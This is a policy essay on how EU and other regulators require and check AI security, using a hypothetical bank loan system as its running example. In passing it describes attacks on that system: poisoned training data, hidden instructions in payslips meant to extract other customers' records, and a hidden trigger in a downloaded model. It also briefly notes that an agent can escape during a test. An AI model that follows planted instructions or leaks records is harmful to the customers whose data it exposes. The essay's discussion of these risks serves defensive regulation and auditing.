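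The AI Act would matter more if an attacker poisoned the training data and the scoring model began to reject applicants from one ethnic group. This could happen without any leak of personal data, so the GDPR's breach rules might not apply. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats discriminatory credit scoring as a reportable infringement of fundamental rights, but that such infringements count only if they occur on a large scale. Three months of wrong rejections would probably meet that threshold, though a few might not.

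For a bank, the authority under the AI Act is its financial supervisor, so both reports may reach the same organisation. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting, Article 73 limits the duty to report to infringements of fundamental rights. If DORA counts as equivalent, the bank would report forged loans under DORA alone and the discriminatory scoring under the AI Act.

Article 73 also restricts repairs. Until a provider has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The copies that the bank's analysts make as evidence would therefore also help the bank comply, provided the engineers don't overwrite the only copy of the poisoned model when they retrain it.

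## How European Union law makes the requirements binding

Under Article 15(5) of the AI Act, a provider may not put a high-risk system into service unless the system can resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. This duty applies earlier than the Act's reporting duties, which begin when something has gone wrong. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards and requires most providers, including the bank, to check their own compliance.

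### From a legal duty to evidence

One part of Article 15(5) concerns confidentiality attacks. For the loan system, it means that an applicant should not be able to obtain another customer's record by hiding instructions in a payslip. The table follows this requirement through the Act. (The bank's entries are illustrative.)

| Link | What the law asks for | What the bank produces |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty, Article 15(5) | Resilience, through measures that suit the circumstances and the risks | A query tool that can read only the open application |
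| Harmonised standard, Article 40 | Nothing, because standards are voluntary | A list of the clauses it followed, with reasons for any it did not |
| Technical documentation, Article 11 | Proof of compliance, written before the system goes into use | Threat model, description of the query tool, signed report on the 300 test files |
| Conformity assessment, Article 43 | A check against all the requirements | A record of its internal check |
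| Declaration, marking and registration, Articles 47 to 49 | A formal statement that the system complies | A signed EU declaration of conformity, the CE marking and an entry in the EU database |
| Market surveillance, Article 74 | Access for the authority | Documentation, datasets and, in some cases, source code |
| Penalties, Article 99 | Fines for breaches | Proof that it has repaired the fault, which may reduce the fine |

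### The presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Without such a standard, the bank must itself explain why a limited query tool and a test on 300 files satisfy Article 15(5).

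The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. The draft from CEN and CENELEC, prEN 18282, has an annex that relates it to the requirements it aims to cover. The draft excludes conventional security, so the bank could follow every clause and still need other evidence that it had secured its servers and staff accounts.

The draft does not yet give this presumption. CEN and CENELEC submitted it to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and a catalogue entry lists it as unpublished and not harmonised, with a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for the AI Act standards. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

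That one is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. CEN and CENELEC had said a year earlier that its enquiry would open within weeks, so the steps from enquiry to citation took a little under a year. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be cited in about May 2027, seven months before the bank's duties begin. It could easily take longer, because attack tests may be harder to agree on than management procedures. The Commission also reviews the substance of each published standard before deciding whether to cite it, according to its *General FAQ*.

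ETSI adopted EN 304 223 as a European Standard, but the Commission has not cited it for the AI Act. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the standards on high-risk systems. The bank could therefore meet every requirement in EN 304 223 and still have no presumption of conformity. The standard is useful, though, as evidence of good practice, especially while prEN 18282 is unfinished.

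Standards committees therefore strongly influence what the law requires in practice, though outsiders find their work hard to follow. Even the draft from CEN and CENELEC costs at least €149.80 from the German standards body. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the way these organisations develop AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

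### Documentation and the supplier

Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the cybersecurity measures, dated and signed test reports, the standards the provider applied and a plan for monitoring the system in use. If the provider did not apply harmonised standards, it must describe the solutions it chose instead. The draft standard also calls for records of threats and vulnerabilities, so the bank's threat model becomes part of its legal evidence. A supervisor can compare the threat model with what the testers tried.

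The bank cannot document the inner workings of a language model it rents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, eases this problem somewhat. It requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The bank would therefore have a stronger argument for demanding commitments such as advance notice of model changes, and not only the general caveats that Gardhouse and colleagues feared.

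The rule exempts components, other than general-purpose models, that developers publish under a free and open-source licence. If the bank's downloaded image model is exempt, its developer does not have to help the bank, even though the bank's threat model lists a hidden trigger in that model as a risk. The bank remains responsible for the whole system and must itself test the component.

### When a provider may assess itself

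A conformity assessment shows whether a system meets the requirements. Under the Act's internal control procedure, the bank checks that its quality management system complies, that its technical documentation shows the requirements are met, and that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. Following EU rules on banks' internal governance counts as meeting most of the quality management requirements, but not those for risk management, monitoring after release or incident reporting.

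A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself. The table is based on *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
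| Biometric system whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, with exceptions for police and migration authorities |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Depends on the law for that product, but often a notified body |

The delay in standards therefore affects providers differently. A company selling face recognition must use a notified body if the standards it needs are missing. The bank assesses itself either way, so without a standard it has more freedom to choose its measures but no notified body to approve them. It can still hire independent testers, but their approval has no special legal effect.

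A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The bank can avoid repeating the assessment after every quarterly retraining if it describes the planned changes and their limits in the original documentation. That description would probably not cover giving the assistant an email tool.

### Do the procedures suit AI?

Jacobs and colleagues argue that some assessment procedures suit AI poorly because the Act borrows them from older product laws. Under one common combination of them, a notified body examines a sample of the product's design, and the manufacturer then confirms that later units match it. This works for a lift brake because each brake should behave like the sample. But an AI system may behave differently after it learns from new data or meets unfamiliar inputs, so the assessor needs to examine how the organisation handles such changes and check later whether it follows its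 own procedures.

The loan system's classifier began to accept blue-border forgeries only after it was retrained on poisoned feedback, so a single inspection at the start would have found almost nothing wrong. An auditor who only read the bank's procedures could also have missed the problem, because the bank tested each new version. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that assessors have to examine both the system and the organisation.

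Their article assessed the Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment. The proposal would have required an audit of quality management but dropped the AI Act's separate technical checks for AI in products. The European Parliament and Council kept those checks in the adopted text and also required the audit and continuing surveillance, which addresses much of this objection.

Two of the criticisms still apply. The first is about which products count as high-risk. AI in a product is high-risk only if the law on that product requires an outside assessment, and that law may have exceptions that have nothing to do with AI. For example, most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even when a fault could be dangerous. AI used as a safety component in such a device is therefore not subject to any of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15(5).

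The other criticism concerns self-assessment. The notified-body procedure for biometric systems includes repeated audits, but internal control has no equivalent. The bank must monitor its system, yet no notified body checks that it does. Jacobs and colleagues write in a personal capacity, but they work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessment organisations, so they may be inclined to favour outside assessment. The bank's financial supervisor can partly fill the gap if its staff know how to examine a classifier.

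Requiring notified bodies to assess all high-risk systems would also cause problems. The 2026 amendment cites delays in setting up national assessment frameworks as one reason for postponing the duties. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new list of codes distinguishes competence in images, text, generative AI, agents and other technologies, which should help prevent bodies from approving types of AI they are not competent to assess.

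### Later deadlines and older systems

The amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley gives the lack of finished standards as the main reason for the longer delay, which applies to stand-alone uses. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU only gave itself more time. In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and a later deadline does not change that.

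Systems already in use get a further exemption. If the bank starts using its loan system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank's unchanged system has no final deadline.

This gives the bank a reason to keep an old design, even a weak one. Replacing the assistant with two separate models, one that reads payslips and one that chooses tools, would be safer but could bring the whole system under the Act. Routine retraining on new data might not count as a design change, although it can alter the system's behaviour considerably. Guidelines could reduce this incentive by stating that a security repair alone is not a significant change. Even without such guidelines, the bank still has duties under financial and data protection law.

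### Supervision and fines

The amendment gives the EU AI Office exclusive power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Banks' lending systems are an exception and stay with their financial supervisors, even if the bank trained the underlying language model itself.

The supervisor can demand the documentation and the training and test data. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. If it reads that no attack succeeded on 300 files but finds that each file received only five attempts instead of 50, it can order corrective action, restrict the system or have the bank withdraw it. It can also take these measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

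The maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to a provider's other duties for high-risk systems. For a bank with a turnover of €4 billion, it would be €120 million. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which would be €40 million for the same bank. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Parliament and Council extended this protection to slightly larger firms. Member states set the detailed rules, so banks in different countries may face different penalties for similar failures.

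### The Cyber Resilience Act and certification

Unlike the bank, a software company that sold the same loan system to other banks would probably have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act. Most of that law's duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for credit scoring.

Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, so the company would not have to prove its cybersecurity twice. The company must satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and its declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Good passwords and regular patches would therefore not be enough if the company had never tested its assistant for prompt injection.

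The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can still require different assessors. If the Cyber Resilience Act classes a product as important or critical, that Act's procedures apply to its requirements, even where the AI Act would let the provider assess itself. Standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act are also late. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

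An EU cybersecurity certificate can also give a presumption of conformity with Article 15, but only for the requirements it covers and only if the Commission has cited the certification scheme in the Official Journal. The first EU scheme, EUCC, suits products such as smart cards and secure chips. A certified chip in the bank's server would be little evidence that the classifier resists altered payslips.

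### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The bank's supplier may have security duties of its own under Article 55. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Besides reporting serious incidents, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

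No harmonised standard exists for these duties, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply, but it gives no presumption of conformity. Under the code, a provider names the attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. Stopping these attackers corresponds roughly to level 3 on RAND's scale, so a provider could meet this minimum and remain open to theft by a capable state.

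Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and on an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI. The Commission also plans a third-party assessment capability for 2027. This could make the AI Office less dependent on providers' own test results, if the assessors can examine unreleased models and the computers that hold the weights. But even a thorough assessment of the supplier's model would not show whether the bank's own query tool was secure.

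### Is "appropriate" too vague?

Article 15(5) requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This lets the bank put its effort where it works best, for example into phoning employers rather than making its classifier more robust. A rule requiring 80% robust accuracy could force the bank to use a classifier that works worse for honest applicants, with little benefit if staff already confirm every salary. A fixed number would also go out of date as attacks improved.

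The same flexibility helps a bank that has done too little. It could skip the phone calls and argue that a loan officer checks every draft, even if she has little time for each. Because the bank chooses the threats, sets the threshold and assesses itself, the supervisor may have to dispute many plausible judgements. The draft standard would not fully settle such disputes, because it also allows providers to use measures they justify themselves.

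European data protection law has used similar wording for years, and authorities have enforced it. In 2020, Britain's data protection authority fined British Airways £20 million over a 2018 breach, citing available protections the airline had not used, such as multi-factor authentication. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a compensation claim after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a breach alone does not prove that security was inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate.

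These cases suggest that a supervisor could act against a bank that gave its assistant access to every customer's record, because limiting access is a well-established precaution. It would be harder to show that a 5% success rate for hidden instructions was too high, since specialists have not agreed on a tolerable rate. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 15, which could include worked examples that state the attacker, the number of attempts and the acceptable harm. A bank could still choose different measures, but its supervisor could compare them with those examples.

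## Other ways for a regulator to set the requirements

The EU gives the bank a flexible duty and lets it check its own compliance, but the bank can be fined if the result is inadequate. Other governments have taken different approaches, and a regulator drafting a new rule can borrow from several of them.

### Fixed controls or required outcomes

A rule can require a control, such as "the assistant's database login may read only the open application", or an outcome, such as "no applicant may obtain another customer's record". An inspector can check the control in minutes by looking at the login's permissions, and a small lender knows exactly what to buy. But the lender has no reason to do more, and the control may stop protecting anyone once engineers add a second tool. An outcome requirement still applies after such changes, but somebody has to measure whether it is met, and a test on 300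 files that finds no failures still leaves an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

China sets numerical requirements for outcomes. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* reports that a provider needs at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 blocked keywords. The table gives the pass rates in TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that preceded the standard.

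| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

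The last row is a good idea, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. The numbers also make it harder for a provider to pass on five easy questions. But the numbers mainly concern content. CSET (2025) connects the standards to the Chinese leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A 90% pass rate would be far too low for a test of whether a model leaks customer records, because an applicant can keep trying.

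The standard is less strict than its numbers make it seem. The official text, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), puts the assessment methods in an annex marked as informative, and the "T" in GB/T means the whole standard is only recommended. Providers still have a strong reason to follow it because they need the regulator to accept their filing.

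Britain took a third approach, prescribing activities. In January 2025, its technology department published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which ETSI developed into EN 304 223. Under the code, developers should model threats, keep inventories and test. Like the ETSI standard, it sets no pass rate, so it suits many kinds of system but allows weak tests.

For the loan system, a regulator should prescribe specific controls wherever ordinary code can prevent the harm. No single control stops forged payslips or bad recommendations, so for those the regulator should specify the required outcome instead.

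### Self-assessment or outside audit

The bank's engineers know the loan system better than outside testers do and can test it quickly and cheaply, but they also want it to pass. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies tries to combine the benefits of internal and outside testing. At least once a year, companies must have qualified staff or outsiders try to break into their systems, which is called a penetration test. The chief executive and the head of security then certify compliance or admit in writing where the company fell short. Only the largest companies need an independent audit, which internal auditors may carry out if the company doesn't influence their decisions.

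The US federal government has secured promises of outside audits from the largest AI developers through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. A company sets internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees the rest. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

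The accord had no dates, but in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
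| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditor doesn't have to finish by any set date. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, with auditors due a month before the minimum standards. Because those standards are internal, each auditor may be measuring a company against rules that the company wrote.

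The accord asks each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is correct. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

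### What makes an audit worth having

An auditor first needs access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, so they can look for problems that the company did not think to report. For the bank, comparable access would include the classifier's weights, the assistant's logs and the right to question a loan officer without her manager present.

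The auditor also has to be competent in the right subject. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither group can automatically assess everything. A financial auditor could confirm that the bank's test report exists and is signed, but might not notice that the gradient-based attack did worse than the query-only one, from which a specialist would conclude that the test was faulty.

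Funding is the hardest problem. Anthropic pays METR nothing for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its funds come from individuals, charities and public bodies. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Evaluators that take no fees can still be accused of bias for other reasons. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

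Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more doubtful. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two had already formed a business group in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture seems to fail that condition. Some signatories lead evaluation organisations that would benefit if companies adopted the condition, but it is also ordinary practice in financial auditing.

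Charities will not pay to audit every bank's loan system, so a regulator needs another way to keep an auditor's income from depending on what the client wants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested one way with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of the plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some measurements.

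Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the fee alone may not explain the result. Testing a language model's security is also harder than measuring airborne particles, because two honest testers may get different results from the same model. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that letting clients choose their auditors can make audits unreliable.

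Finally, an auditor needs to be able to publish bad news. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require the removal of material in narrow categories such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, which discourages unjustified removals. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants auditors to have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and direct access to the company's board. The bank's auditor could publish the number of attempts and successes without giving the wording of a successful attack.

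### Approval before release or supervision afterwards

Approval before release makes most sense when a company can't undo the harm. Nobody can recall model weights once strangers have copied them, whereas a bank can withdraw a faulty assistant the same day. The regulator also has more influence before a launch, while the company is waiting for approval. But approval takes time and skilled staff, and it is based only on the system as it was on the day of the test.

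China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The country's internet regulator had recorded 302 such services by the end of 2024. The measures don't cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese bank used the loan system, its assistant would probably need no filing, even though it reads files from strangers, because only loan officers use it. CSET questions how far companies rushing out new models will follow the standards.

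Britain tests leading models without having to approve them. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The US government had blocked testers outside the US from getting such models. A regulator that relies on voluntary access can lose it for reasons unrelated to safety.

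Most of the British plans of October 2026 deal with what happens after an AI system is released. Three public bodies will develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, and ministers want to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The government also reports that a central monitoring service cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. Faster repair helps, but this figure doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded in the meantime. Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks warned that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless companies can see what their agents are doing at the time.

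A company may also stage a release on its own initiative. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks, then added 150 organisations in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). This gives defenders a chance to repair their software first, but the company decides who gets protection early, and a small lender is unlikely to be included. President Trump's executive order of the same month also relies on cooperation, calling for the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on protecting information systems (quoted in EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026).

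Neither approval before launch nor supervision afterwards would be enough on its own for the loan system. Approval before launch would have missed the blue-border forgeries. Supervision could come too late if the bank gives the assistant an email tool, because one successful injection could send out customer records that can't be recovered. A regulator could approve new tools in advance and supervise routine retraining afterwards.

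### Duties triggered by use or by capability

California's SB 53 applies mainly according to the size of the model, whereas the EU's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering, and how far they use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

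If a language model's capabilities trigger the security requirements, the duty falls on the supplier. Only the supplier can guard the model's weights or train it to resist injections, and one improvement protects every customer. The duty can also begin before anyone has decided how to use the model. This matters because an agent can escape during a test, when the model may have no customers.

But the computation used in training is a crude measure of danger. The bank's classifier needed a tiny fraction of 10^26 calculations, and a forger who fools it can still take €20,000. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, that model may fall below the threshold. The authorities would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the requirements would cover more harmless models each time.

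A use trigger avoids this problem because it depends on what the model is used for, such as lending, and not on the model's size. New York's financial regulation applies to companies the state licenses and requires them to protect customer data whether or not they use AI. The disadvantage is that companies repeat each other's work. If 500 banks rent the same model, each has to test it for the same injection attacks, even though none of them can fix it.

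The two triggers work best together. The supplier would have to protect the weights, run general attack tests and give notice of model changes. The lender would have to test its own tools, data and staff checks. Without a duty on the supplier, a small lender has little chance of getting the information it needs.

### Voluntary commitments or penalties

The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms similarly. Its main advantage is speed. The companies agreed on dates nine weeks after signing, whereas legislators often need years. A voluntary text can also be a trial version of a binding one. Britain's code became a European standard in less than a year, and the accord states that the government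 may later turn its measures into law.

Voluntary promises have uneven results, though. Anthropic announced METR's access 16 days after signing. At that point OpenAI had not published a plan for bringing in evaluators, according to IT之家. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. The accord provides no penalty for a company that misses the 31 December deadline.

A developer that breaks a public promise about security might still face legal action. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security, as it did in 2020 when it accused Zoom of exaggerating its encryption. It could bring a similar complaint against a developer that announced an independent audit and never had one done. This risk gives companies a reason to keep their public promises, but also to make them vague.

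A penalty has to be large enough to matter. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in that group and a much smaller share for the biggest. New York allows $3 million for repeated violations. But very large fines encourage companies to hide failures. For the loan system, a regulator could reserve heavy fines for false reports and untested systems, and be more lenient with a lender that finds and reports its own leak.

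### Did mandatory assessment reduce breaches?

The longest-running example is payment-card security, where card companies have required merchants to follow a common standard since the mid-2000s. Large merchants need a formal annual assessment, usually by an outside assessor they pay, while small ones fill in a questionnaire. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months attackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

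Verizon, which investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that no company it had investigated in ten years had been fully compliant when the breach occurred. Defenders of the standard often cite this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators examine a company much more closely after a breach than assessors did before, and the breach itself usually shows that some control had failed. In the same report, fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing, which is a strong argument for repeated tests.

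Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme requires five basic controls and has two levels, one self-assessed and one independently tested. The government says that organisations with those controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to join, so the scheme itself probably accounts for only part of the difference.

Since March 2023, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration require a cybersecurity plan for new connected medical devices. The rule generally does not apply to older devices, and hospitals keep devices for many years, so it is too early to expect a clear fall in attacks.

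The best results come from rules other than assessment requirements. From October 2015, US card networks made the bank or merchant that had not adopted chip cards pay for counterfeit fraud in shops. Visa reported that by March 2019 such fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had upgraded, although some fraud moved online. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they required companies to tell customers about breaches, and found that identity theft from breaches fell by about 6%. The evidence that mandatory assessment alone prevents breaches is weak, so a regulator should combine assessment with specific controls and consequences for failure.

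### A model rule for the loan system

The following rule combines one fixed control with required outcomes. (Its numbers are illustrative.)

1. Scope: the rule covers every lender that uses a model to score applicants, read their documents or draft decisions, whether the lender built the system or bought it.
2. Access: the lender's software must refuse any request from a model for records outside the open application.
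3. Tests: before release, testers who did not build the system attack it as applicants who know its defences. They make 50 attempts on each of 300 files to obtain another customer's record. They also send 300 forged applications through the whole process, including the staff's checks.
4. Threshold: the lender may not use the system if any file yields another customer's record or any forged application leads to an approved loan.
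5. Retest: the lender repeats the relevant tests after any change to a model, a tool or a source of training data, within 30 days of learning about a new attack on its defences, and at least once a year.
6. Incident plan: someone can cut off the model's access within 30 minutes at any hour. The lender keeps a tested earlier version and practises restoring it every year.
7. Proof: a director signs a report that states the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the result of every run, including failed ones. The supervisor can demand the report and repeat any test.

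The threshold for forgeries is a compromise. The lender would need about 6,000 test applications to show that forgery is unprofitable. At 12 minutes each, these would take 1,200 hours of staff time, so the rule requires only weaker evidence.

If the regulator wanted only fixed controls, it would replace parts 3 and 4 with a list of controls, such as the limited query tool, a phone call to every employer and a second signature on large loans. A small lender might document these controls in five days, for about €3,000, but nobody would discover that the staff skip the phone calls on busy days. If the regulator wanted only outcomes, it would delete part 2. The lender could then protect records in some cheaper way, for example by removing the assistant's database access, but would still have to pay for the tests.

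The choice of who does the testing has a larger effect on the cost. Suppose a lender has 12 employees and receives 10 applications a day, or 2,500 a year. The table estimates its costs in the first year. (All prices are illustrative.)

| Part of the rule | Self-assessment | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An employee or contractor who did not build the system | A firm that the supervisor assigns |
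| Who receives the report | The supervisor, on request | The supervisor directly, and the public in summary |
| Attack testing | €7,200 (12 days at €600) | €30,000 (20 days at €1,500) |
| Staff time to help the auditor | – | €2,400 |
| Model fees for 15,000 attempts | €1,500 | €1,500 |
| Handling 300 forged applications | €2,400 | €2,400 |
| One-day drill for four people | €1,280 | €1,280 |
| Total | €12,380 | €37,580 |

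The outside audit costs this lender about €15 per application, compared with €5 for self-assessment. The larger bank handles about 75,000 applications a year, so the same audit would cost it 50 cents per application. Desai, whose company would earn such fees, also warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller firms.

Small lenders often buy the same product, so they could share much of the testing. If 20 of them used one system and four-fifths of the attack testing covered its common parts, each would pay €1,200 for the shared part and €6,000 for its own settings. Each lender's total would fall to €14,780, only €2,400 more than self-assessment. Each would still need its own test of the query tool, because one wrong setting could expose its customers.

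A regulator could let small lenders test 60 files instead of 300. This would save money, but a clean result would give an upper bound of about 5% instead of 1%, and a small lender's customers have just as much to lose from a leak.
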